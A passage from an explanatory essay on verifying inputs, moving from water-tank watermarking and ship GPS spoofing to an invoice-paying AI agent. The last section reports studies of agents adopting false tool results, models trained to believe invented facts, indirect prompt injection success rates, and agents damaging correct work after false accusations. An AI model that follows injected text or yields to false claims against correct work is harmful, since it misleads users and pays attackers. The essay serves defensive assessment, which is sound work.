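| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

Larger samples improved detection but delayed the alarm. The sixth tank shows that a method can work well on most of a plant and still leave a weak point, so an assessor should test each unit separately.

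Ahmed and colleagues didn't consider a supplier who makes the recording after the random movements have begun. Such a recording would also contain a watermark, though an old one, and a test that compares only distributions might not detect the recording. The coin test would still detect it, because that test compares each change with the latest toss.

The physical equipment also limited the design. Flow hardly responded to small valve movements, or to any movement outside the chosen range, and it needed time to settle after each one. Frequent movements use more energy and wear out the valves, but holding each position for longer gives a supplier more time to learn it. The method doesn't suit valves that can only be fully open or shut, though a designer could perhaps vary how long such a valve stays open.

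### When the supplier sees the valve move

The coin test fails if the supplier learns the result of each toss before it has to send the next reading. If it knows that the valve has let in an extra 0.1 cubic metres, it can add 1 centimetre to its false reading. It could learn the result from the command on the network, from a sensor on the pipe or by predicting the output of a poor random number generator. The designer has to block all three, but each result needs to stay secret only until the reading has arrived.

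Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2017), in *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks*, used 200 simulations of a chemical plant to measure the effect of losing the secret. In the median run, the alarm was on for more than 90 per cent of the attack when the attacker only replayed recorded readings, but for about 20 per cent when the attacker had observed the commands and readings and learned how the plant responded. Switching between several kinds of random signal helped against attackers who used a simple method of learning, but was less effective against those who built a more precise model of the plant.

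*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a watermark for use against an attacker who knows the system but sees only some of its live signals, and who uses those signals to construct believable readings.

### Why one theorem finds active tests useless

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo prove that secret test signals don't reduce the set of undetectable attacks. This is compatible with the results on watermarks, which rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

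The proof relies on the system being linear, which means its output is the sum of its response to the attack and its response to the test signal. The attack doesn't change the response to the test signal, so an attack that imitated normal operation before the test still imitates it during the test.

Suppose an attacker secretly pumps water into the tank, raising the depth by 1 centimetre a minute, and also controls the gauge's signal. They take each true reading and subtract the total depth they have added. If the coin test lets in another centimetre of water, the true reading rises by 1 centimetre, and so does the false one. The attacker does not need to know about the coin, because the true readings already contain its effect. The tank overflows after 100 minutes, with the false readings still near 2.00 metres.

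A replay discards the true readings, which contain the response to the test. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore conclude that replays are not worst-case attacks.

| | Replay | Satchidanandan and Kumar's supplier | Pasqualetti and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows how the process works** | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| **Uses the true state as it changes** | No | Can do | Yes |
| **Knows the secret signal** | No | No | Not needed |
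| **Can interfere with the process directly** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Effect of a secret signal** | Exposes the replay | Limits the false data | Rules out no further attacks |

Satchidanandan and Kumar's supplier may also know the system and its true state, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference. But that supplier can add water only by falsifying the readings so that the controller adds it, and the two tests limit how much it can falsify them. An assessor considering a watermark should therefore ask who could alter the process and also use live data to alter the readings. A watermark also can't expose the gauge that has always read 0.50 metres low, because that gauge responds normally to every movement of the valve.

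### What a signature proves

A system can also check where a message came from. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. With a digital signature, the sender signs the message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

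In both cases, a valid result shows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. An old signed reading will still pass unless it includes a time or serial number that the receiver checks. A valid result doesn't show that the sensor measured the right thing, so the gauges at Taum Sauk could have sent their false levels with valid signatures.

Authentication also can't stop someone who has legitimate access. Satchidanandan and Kumar give the example of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a former employee used valid credentials to issue harmful commands. They conclude that any authorised party could be an adversary, and they designed their watermark to supplement a secure network.

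Another method alters each reading at the sensor in a secret way and reverses the change at the controller. Unlike a random valve movement, this doesn't disturb the process. But it protects only the link between the two devices, so it can't detect tampering with the sensor itself.

### Authenticating only some of the messages

Small devices may lack the computing power or network capacity to authenticate every message. Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, ask whether occasional authentication is enough. Their attacker can alter the data from any number of sensors and knows the whole system and when it will authenticate messages. The system looks for the state that explains its readings with the fewest corrupted sensors.

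If sensor messages are not authenticated, an attacker can make the estimation error in some systems of this kind grow without limit and trigger no alarm, even if the physical process is stable. Khazraei and Pajic prove that authenticating messages from some of the sensors once in every interval of limited length keeps the error bounded. The result assumes a linear system, noise of limited size and an attacker who stays hidden, and it holds for only some types of detector.

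In the tank, the detector limits how far false readings can be from the true depth. Suppose the gauge is accurate, but someone can alter its readings on the network, and only one reading an hour is authenticated. If the controller doesn't compare each reading with the one before, the readings in between can be wrong by any amount. Now suppose the detector raises an alarm whenever the apparent change in depth differs from what the flows would produce by more than 0.5 centimetres a minute. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must bring the false readings back to the true depth by the next authenticated reading. The error can therefore grow for at most 30 minutes before it has to shrink, so it never exceeds 15 centimetres.

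An attacker who doesn't mind being caught at the end of the hour could push the error to 30 centimetres. The tank would overflow when the error reached 100 centimetres, which would take 200 minutes, so a designer should authenticate a reading more often than that and leave time for someone to respond. Authenticating one reading a day would still limit the error, but the tank could overflow before the next authenticated reading.

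### Authenticated satellite signals

Navigation satellites broadcast data about their orbits and clocks, and a receiver calculates its position from these data and the time each signal takes to arrive. In July 2025, the European system Galileo began operating a service that authenticates the data on its open civilian signals. A satellite sends a tag with its data and reveals the key for checking the tag only later. To forge a valid tag, an attacker would need the key before its release, and a receiver with a roughly correct clock can tell whether a tag arrived before the key was released.

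This protects only receivers that check the tags, and it authenticates the data but not the signals' arrival times. If someone rebroadcasts genuine signals after a short delay, the tags can remain valid while the receiver calculates the wrong position. As with the signed gauge reading, a genuine message leads to a false conclusion.

Protecting the arrival times requires authentication in the part of the signal that receivers use for timing. The US Air Force Research Laboratory launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, in August 2025, partly to test such a method for GPS. Ordinary civilian GPS signals had no authentication at that time. A test satellite doesn't protect existing receivers, so an assessor needs to check which signals a receiver uses and what it does when authentication fails.

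### Which secret each defence needs

Every one of these tests relies on something that the supplier doesn't know or can't control. An assessor should write down what that is for each defence, who protects it and what would happen if they failed:

| Defence | What the supplier must not have | What follows if the supplier has it |
|---|---|---|
| **Random test signal** | The value of each movement before the next reading is due | False readings can include the right response |
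| **Message authentication code** | The shared key | Any false reading can carry a valid tag |
| **Digital signature** | The sender's private key | Any false reading can carry a valid signature |
| **Occasional authentication** | The key, though the timetable can be public | The error may no longer have a limit |
| **Secretly altered readings** | The method of altering them | False readings look normal once the controller reverses the change |
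| **Satellite data with delayed keys** | Each key before its release, or control of the receiver's clock | Forged navigation data can pass the check |

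## A worked assessment of ships that navigate by satellite

A modern ship has many more instruments than the water tank, but most of its displays take their position from one receiver of satellite signals, such as GPS. Jamming drowns out these signals, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, which lets an attacker choose a wrong position that the receiver then reports as valid.

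### Which displays depend on the receiver

Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, traced which instruments on a ship's bridge depend on satellites:

| Channel | What it measures | Dependence on satellites |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite receiver** | Position, movement over the ground, time | Complete |
| **Radar** | Distance and direction of objects | None for the basic picture |
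| **Gyrocompass** | Heading | Slight, since an error of tens of kilometres turns it by only about a degree |
| **Speed log** | Speed through the water | None |
| **Depth sounder** | Depth of water under the ship | None |
| **Crew's eyes** | Landmarks, buoys, colour of the water | None |
| **Broadcasts from other ships** | Those ships' positions | Nearly complete, through their own receivers |

The receiver sends the ship's position to the electronic chart, which plots it on a map, to the transponder, which broadcasts it to others, and to the radar, which uses it to give the latitude and longitude of the objects it detects. Because all three get the position from the same receiver, an officer who finds that they agree has not independently confirmed it.

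The autopilot also depends on the receiver. One part holds a heading using the compass and needs no satellites. Another part calculates the heading that will keep the ship on its planned track, using the position from the receiver. A false position can therefore change the ship's course even when the compass is working correctly.

A near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef shows how several displays can be wrong at once. An antenna fault made the GPS unit send false positions to the chart, the radars and other equipment, and no alarm sounded. According to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, Australian investigators found that the crew and the pilot were relying on GPS alone. The pilot had brought a portable navigation unit but hadn't set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors, so it showed the same false positions.

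Whoever controls another ship's position broadcasts may be dishonest. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, describe the *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil. Its broadcasts placed it inland near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route showed no such errors. They conclude that the tanker was probably falsifying its own position.

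### Whether the crew can refuse a position

Jamming is usually easy to notice. The receiver shows that it has no position, alarms sound, and the chart may switch to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one, the heading and the speed. Spoofing often triggers no alarm. Many receivers check whether the satellite signals are consistent with one another, but false signals can pass that check if they are consistent too.

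The crew can still reject a position that makes no sense, but they then need another way to find the ship's position. *GPS interference in geopolitical conflict zones* (2025), by the marine insurer Gard, describes two claims that Gard handled. In one, the displays on a ship about to leave a Red Sea port showed it in a desert. The master refused to sail without a working GPS, and the interference kept the ship in port for more than a week.

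In the other, a ship lost its GPS signal in the Red Sea and the crew carried on, using the chart's estimated position. Hours later they noticed a strange colour in the water and took it for seaweed. The ship hit a coral reef at 11.3 knots, more than 40 nautical miles from its estimated position on the chart. The crew trusted that estimate too much after losing the signal, so no deception was needed to mislead them.

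The ship's managers learned its real position through LRIT, a system that reports ships' positions to governments. Gard recommends such tracking as a check because it uses a different satellite link from GPS. But LRIT equipment normally relies on a satellite navigation receiver for the position it sends, so an assessor should find out which receiver it uses before counting LRIT as an independent source.

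Aircraft face both kinds of interference. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites figures from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, which counted 25,756 reports of jamming, up 58 per cent, and 10,497 of spoofing, up 375 per cent, from January 2023 to September 2024. A separate ICAO working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in a single month of 2024. The two datasets may cover different flights, but the gap suggests that many encounters go unreported.

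### A false drift that looks like a current

A ship in a desert is an easy error to spot. An assessor should worry more about a false position that an ordinary event would explain. Suppose a ship is heading east and its reported position starts to slide slowly south:

| | A current is pushing the ship south | The reported position is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite receiver** | Position slides south | Position slides south |
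| **Gyrocompass** | Heading is still east | Heading is still east |
| **Speed log** | Speed through the water is steady | Speed through the water is steady |
| **Radar distance to a headland in the north** | Grows | Stays the same |
| **Right action** | Steer slightly north | Keep the same heading |

The speed log can't detect the current because the current carries the ship and the surrounding water together. Crews normally estimate a current by comparing the satellite position with dead reckoning, so they mistake a false drift in the satellite position for a current and steer north to correct for it. The chart then shows the ship back on its track while the ship actually moves north of it, just as the water in the tank rose while the gauge read 2.00 metres.

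Only the radar can distinguish the two situations in this example, and only when there is something within range to detect. Bhatti and Humphreys put the range of ship's radar at 20 kilometres or less. Near land, officers can lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and see whether the coastlines match. But tides, coarse charts and radar errors often cause a mismatch even when the position is right, so many crews don't trust the comparison. A depth sounder can help where the seabed slopes and the chart is detailed, but it measures only the water beneath the ship, so it can't warn of a rock ahead.

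### How far the ship can move between independent fixes

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys tested this on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's consent. At first they made the reported position drift sideways by 0.5 metres per second. The captain kept correcting the course to hold the reported position within 200 metres of the planned track, and these corrections took the yacht itself more than 200 metres off it.

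The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* notes that the crew knew about the test in advance but couldn't detect the course changes because the yacht was out of sight of land. The experiment therefore shows that watching the instruments isn't enough. The researchers worked from on board, so the test doesn't establish how easily an outsider could do the same.

Afterwards, the researchers ran the recorded data through a consistency check that compared the satellite position with dead reckoning every 250 seconds. It didn't detect the slow drift before the error reached 200 metres. It caught a later drift of 2 metres per second in time in four of the five timings they tried. The yacht's speed log wasn't working, so they had to assume a constant speed. But even for a ship with working instruments, they calculated that the worst drift they considered has about a two-thirds chance of taking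 the ship 3 kilometres off its track undetected, if the check may give one false alarm a month.

An independent fix, such as a radar distance from a charted landmark, limits the error. Crews using paper charts fixed their position at least once an hour, and as often as every three minutes in difficult waters. If the reported position drifts by 0.2 metres per second and the crew take a fix every 30 minutes, the ship can move

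0.2 × 30 × 60 = 360 metres

off its track before the next fix. Other intervals give:

| Time between fixes | Drift of 0.2 m per second | Drift of 0.5 m per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 36 m | 90 m |
| 10 minutes | 120 m | 300 m |
| 30 minutes | 360 m | 900 m |
| 60 minutes | 720 m | 1,800 m |

A drift of 0.2 metres per second is about 0.4 knots, the speed of an ordinary current. A ship moving at 10 knots would correct for it by turning only about 2 degrees.

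An error of 360 metres does no harm on the open sea, with the nearest hazard 5 kilometres away, if the next fix corrects it, but it puts a ship aground in a narrow channel. If a ship 40 metres wide is in the middle of a channel 300 metres wide, it has 130 metres of water on each side. It reaches the edge in 650 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, so a fix every 30 minutes could come 19 minutes too late.

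Taking a fix every three minutes may not keep the ship safe, because fixes have errors too. If a radar fix can be wrong by 50 metres, the crew have no reason to worry about a difference of 36 metres at the first fix. At the second, the difference is 72 metres and they have less than five minutes left. The ship covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time, while Raymaker and colleagues say that large ships need 1.9 to 3.7 kilometres to stop or turn significantly. A small correction might still save the ship even if it cannot stop in time.

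In a channel like this, the crew need to compare the satellite position with other evidence continuously. One way is parallel indexing, in which an officer draws a line on the radar screen that a fixed landmark's echo should follow if the ship stays on its track. If the echo leaves the line, the ship has left its track, whatever position the satellite receiver shows.

### What gave the false positions away

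Real incidents have mostly been discovered through much cruder errors. Raymaker and colleagues looked for such errors in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a ship if, for half an hour, at least 70 per cent of its reports were more than 5 kilometres from where its earlier movement predicted, implied a speed above 60 knots, or put it on land. They then kept only the areas where several ships were flagged at the same time, which excluded faulty equipment and ships deliberately broadcasting false data. Jamming mostly leaves gaps in a ship's track, so the method isn't designed to count it.

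This left 31 areas, and the evidence for spoofing was strong in 22 of them. Independent reports support 13 of the 22. For the other nine, the only evidence is the pattern of the ships' positions. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, the positions of nearly 200 ships jumped at the same time on 31 December 2024. Elsewhere, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles or to gather at an airport in Jordan.

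One of the areas was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* later ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. gCaptain reports that ships in the region had complained of hours of GPS interference the day before. Three days after the grounding, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the data company Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause. The positions the ship broadcast had made large jumps, at one point to some 80 kilometres inland. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) cites a casualty report that describes these jumps as evidence of jamming, but spoofing is what produces a false position on land.

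Outside analysts made these attributions without an official accident report. The strongest support comes from Raymaker and colleagues, who found that other ships had jumped onto the same line in January, at a latitude that matched to the fifth decimal place. That makes a fault in the *MSC Antonia*'s own receiver unlikely. But tracking data can't show which display the officers were following, or why they kept going after such obvious jumps.

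Interference that precedes an accident did not necessarily cause it. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) quotes the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, who attributed two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference. The tanker *Front Eagle* broadcast false positions before it collided with another tanker in June 2025, but the law firm HFW says the false positions played no part.

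The GPS interference off Long Beach, California, on 29 January 2026 probably had no hostile purpose. According to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), seven ships reported losing GPS within an hour. One container ship's broadcasts showed a speed of more than 100 knots, and another ship stopped broadcasting for nearly an hour. The ships may therefore have experienced both false positions and loss of position. All of them reached port safely, in clear weather. The local harbour safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS testing event was the likely cause. The US Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests, so a crew that had read it would have had reason to distrust the receiver that night.

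Norway runs tests of this kind on the island of Andøya. At the 2024 event, tracking screens showed a rescue helicopter making tight, overlapping turns that it never made. In a separate demonstration, false signals took about 40 minutes to move the test site's mapped position into the Norwegian Sea. TechSpot's headline, *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026), merges the two, although the article describes them separately. The Norwegian team also measured how far the false signals shifted a clock by comparing it with one connected by optical fibre to a receiver outside the test area, where the interference couldn't reach.

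| Case | What gave the false position away |
|---|---|
| **Yacht, slow drift, 2013** | Nothing that the crew or the consistency check noticed |
| **Yacht, faster drift, 2013** | Disagreement with dead reckoning |
| **Andøya, 2024** | A test site on land appeared to be at sea |
| **Ship in a Red Sea port** | A position in a desert |
| ***MSC Antonia*, 2025** | Large jumps and a position far inland |
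| **Long Beach, 2026** | Jumps and an impossible speed |

A steady drift of 0.2 metres per second at sea would produce none of the signs in the last four rows. The method that Raymaker and colleagues used would also miss it, because they predicted each position from the ones just before it. A slow drift moves the prediction along with the report, so the gap between them never reaches 5 kilometres. They say that their count is a lower bound. Their results show that crude spoofing is common, but leave open how often subtle spoofing happens.

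### Which remedies add an independent source

A second GPS receiver protects a ship against a loose cable but not against false signals, which reach both receivers at once. Second receivers became standard after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995, 31 kilometres off its track. Its antenna cable had come loose, and its GPS unit had switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing.

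Several newer products use satellites in low orbits, whose signals are stronger when they reach the ship. MarineLink's *Shipping's Tschudi Group Makes Anti-Spoofing Investment* reports trials of positioning through Iridium, a network of communications satellites. Cockfield (2026), in *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*, describes a satellite used by the company Xona whose signals are about 100 times stronger than those of GPS. A stronger signal is harder to drown out, but whether the system is independent of GPS depends on how it gets its own time and position. Xona's satellite receives GPS signals to check that the two systems agree, so an assessor should ask what it does when they disagree.

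Land-based eLoran transmitters offer ships another source of position data. eLoran works without satellites, but only where someone has built the transmitters. According to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), the British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran for ships' navigation systems.

| Remedy | What it adds against spoofing |
|---|---|
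| **Second GPS receiver** | Another display of the same false position |
| **Pilot's unit connected to the ship's sensors** | Another display |
| **Receiver for Galileo or another satellite system** | A partly separate source, since one attacker may falsify several systems |
| **Spoofing-resistant antenna or authenticated signals** | A better chance of refusing false signals, but no other position |
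| **Low-orbit satellites** | An independent source, if they don't rely on GPS |
| **eLoran** | An independent source within its coverage |
| **Motion sensors that track the ship's movement** | An independent source for a while, until their errors build up |
| **Radar fixes and parallel indexing** | An independent source near land, already on board |
| **Maps of spoofing hot spots** | A warning of where to be suspicious, but no position |

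As with two gauges, a single independent source can reveal a conflict but not settle it. In a channel with clear landmarks, radar and the crew's eyes together can do both, and the cheapest improvement is to make sure the crew use them. Gard reports that entering a position by hand takes three clicks on some electronic charts and thirteen on others, which discourages crews from doing it. Out of sight of land, radar and landmarks can't help, and a low-orbit or ground-based signal would add far more protection than a third GPS receiver.

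### Whether a turn would expose a false position

A crew that suspects the receiver can change course and see whether the reported position follows. This would expose a position that doesn't respond to the ship's movements, such as the airport in Jordan or the straight line in the Red Sea, but not one that follows every turn while a small error grows. Such an error doesn't change the response to the test, just as the constant gauge error doesn't change the response to a random valve movement.

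A better test checks the satellite position against a feature at a known place. Before entering a narrow channel, the crew can use the satellite position to predict when the ship will cross a steep slope on the seabed or pass a fixed beacon, then watch the depth sounder or the beacon to see whether the prediction is right. If the slope runs along the side of the channel, crossing it at an angle will reveal a sideways error. The crew have to do this while the ship still has room to turn back.

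## A worked assessment of AI agents that act on what they read

Suppose a company uses an agent built on a language model to approve invoices. Suppliers email their invoices, and the agent reads each one, compares it with earlier emails from the same supplier, and pays anything up to £5,000 without asking a person. Almost everything the agent learns about an invoice comes from whoever sent it, so it has little independent evidence to check the invoice against, whereas a ship that navigates by satellite also has a compass and a depth sounder.

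### Five channels that end up as one text

| Channel | What it gives the invoice agent | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | General knowledge, such as what an invoice looks like | The authors of the training texts and the model's developer |
| **Instructions** | The company's rules for paying | The company |
| **Retrieved documents** | Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who can send an email |
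| **Tool results** | Search results, calculations, reports from other models | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote what it reads |
| **Stored memory** | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, from what it read at the time |

Training data shapes the model before the first invoice arrives. The software joins the other four channels into one sequence of text, and the model generates each new word from the whole sequence. The software marks where each part begins, and developers train models to put the company's instructions above anything in a document, but this priority is only a learned tendency. A language model lacks the barrier of an ordinary program, which can store an invoice in a field that it never runs as a command.

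Information also passes between the channels. If the agent reads a false account number in an email and saves it, next month it will read the number in its own notes. An assessor who counted the email and the note as two sources would be counting one source twice.

The agent meets the definition of evidence closure once its training data is counted as a channel. Training data is a second, older source that the model can compare new claims with. It doesn't help with private facts or events after training ended, and it may not be independent of a web search, since both can draw on the same website. The supplier's bank account number probably wasn't in the training data, so the agent has only one source for the fact that determines where the money goes.

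### How often models accept false tool results

A 2024 study showed that language models readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent and convincing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an earlier study, from 2021, that swapped names in a passage and found that models tended to keep to what they had learned in training, but the 2024 study showed that those swaps had been too crude.

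Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured this in agents. They gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. They altered the relevant part of each tool's result and recorded how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. They also asked the models the same questions without tools, to see how often a false result replaced an answer the model could get right by itself. With plausible false results, the averages were:

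| Tool | False result adopted | False result adopted where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Web search** | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| **Second model** | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| **Code executor** | 35.5% | 33.5% |

On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted 33 to 40 per cent.

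Preferring a search result to memory is often sensible because the world may have changed since training, and the models did adopt more false answers about fast-changing facts. But they also adopted false answers about facts that can't change. All 14 could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

Models adopted implausible claims less often. They adopted an invented name from the search results 36.9 per cent of the time, but an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6 per cent of the time. An invented name is the right kind of answer, and the model may have no information that contradicts it.

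In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tell the user when a document contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. They chose 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that all five models could answer reliably, and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice test, the models mostly chose the document's answer, and only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.

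They then gave the models realistic tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter, so users get the fewest warnings about the errors that are hardest to spot. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused.

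Agents can also accept false claims about their own work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60 per cent of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that their work was right. The invoice agent could face a similar accusation in an email falsely complaining that last month's payment went to the wrong account.

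### What made models resist

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies, with modest results. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent in web search and from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent with the code executor. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew lowered adoption in search further, to 67.6 per cent, but made the models less accurate when the results were true. A "low reliability" label lowered adoption in search to 70.3 per cent. Further training lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, in one model.

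More searching may have helped so little because each question had one fixed false answer, which a second search through the same channel could return again.

An independent source did much better in a small experiment in Bronder's *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026). Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code of a named item, and the records it received sometimes gave a false code. When it also had a tool that looked up the true code, it used the tool in all 144 trials and adopted none of the 96 false codes. The task was artificial and the checking tool was always right, so the result shows what a good second source can do when a model consults it.

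### False facts put in through training

The older source can also be false. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each of 24 false facts, one fact at a time. One set of documents described a world in which bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The trained models used most of these facts in practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven, and in estimates several steps removed from the fact. They usually kept to the facts when told to reason from first principles and throughout a four-turn debate with another model. They held much less firmly to facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. When the researchers instead put a false fact in the prompt, the model used it but often dropped it when challenged.

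Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two methods. To make Qwen3-8B treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, they trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a statement of the relevant fact before each document. They then measured how often the model acted on a new false fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When challenged, the model still abandoned these beliefs more often than models trained on a single fact abandoned that fact.

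Researchers want this ability for safety tests, in which a model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. It also matters to a company that buys a modified model. When an untrained model goes along with a false statement in its prompt, its output usually identifies where the statement came from, and training can remove that clue.

Someone with access to a model's internal activity may be able to find traces of such training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested models trained on false facts, including one about a drug's approval. Using fewer training documents or mixing in more unrelated text weakened the traces but also affected how far the models adopted the false facts.

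### Injected instructions

A document can also contain text that the model mistakes for a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (researchers at Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

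Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. In 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. An assessor should ask for figures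 from a setting like the agent's own, and for the number of attempts behind them.

A model that resists injected commands may still accept false claims. Opus 4.8 followed injected commands in 5.5 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, but it adopted about half of the false search answers in Yang and colleagues' test. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a false invoice doesn't need a hidden command. It gives an account number, as every invoice does, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it.

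### Acting without integrity of input

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan made a broader argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025. The OODA loop is a model of decision-making developed for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. It assumes the pilot can trust the observations. But AI agents have to read untrusted sources to be useful, they don't separate data from commands, and their stored memory carries any corruption into the next cycle. An AI model that checks the inputs has the same weaknesses as the one it protects. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure.

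The diagnosis fits the invoice agent well. Reading more accurately won't help the agent, because it may read a false invoice perfectly. Injection rates have fallen since the essay appeared, but that drop concerns planted commands, not false information.

The conclusion is too strong, because an agent doesn't have to check everything at the same speed. The company could pay familiar accounts at once and hold only payments to new ones. A system can also be reliable when some of its parts aren't, as the loyal generals showed, if enough of the parts fail independently. Schneier and Raghavan add that text, unlike a radar echo, isn't constrained by physics. That is true of text in general, but an invoice is subject to something like the tank's volume balance, because the company should pay only for what it ordered and received.

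### Whether a claim gains standing by passing through a tool

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second language model whether a supplier looks genuine, and the answer comes back as a tool result. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the software then treats an opinion as if it were an observation. They call this semantic laundering: a poorly supported claim crosses a trusted interface and comes out with higher standing, although nobody has added any evidence. Their theorem states that circular justification is inevitable in a system that meets three assumptions:

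1. The system treats the agent's statements and its tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as "assert" or "refuse", and statements from language models can influence that status.

The proof takes a claim from the agent and passes it to a tool that contains another language model. By the second assumption, the tool's reply counts as an observation, and by the third, it can affect the status of the original claim, so one model's statement can help justify another's.

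This reasoning is circular only if the second model has nothing to go on except the first model's claim and similar training. If the second model has looked up the supplier in a reliable register, its reply brings in new evidence, even though a language model wrote it. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the theorem also requires a tool that generates opinions, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose tools only query databases.

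Experiments are needed to show whether real systems meet the second assumption, and the paper has none. Agent software commonly returns all tool results in the same form, but models don't accept them all. Yang and colleagues found that, even in web search, agents adopted 68 per cent of plausible false results.

The evidence that models trust information more when it comes from a tool is mixed. In Bronder's first study, Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it came in the model's own earlier message. When a label marked the tool result as unchecked, the model still adopted the code in 15 of 24 trials. In a repeat four days later, it adopted the code from the tool result in 7 of 24 trials and never from its own message. In a third study, the false code didn't have to come from a tool to be adopted. The user announced in advance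 that the model would receive two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, and the model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text.

Yang and colleagues found that the effect of the source depended on the tool. Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of false calculations from a code executor, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output. In web search, the source made almost no difference. The conditions differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

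Semantic laundering is therefore a risk, but the theorem doesn't make it inevitable in practice. Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed remedy is still useful for an assessor's list of channels. It sorts tools into observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (which transform existing observations) and generators (such as language models), and the output of a generator should never count as an observation. The assessor still has to decide which observers to trust, since the gauges at Taum Sauk were observers and gave wrong readings, and a database returns whatever someone entered.

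### What a record of origins can prove

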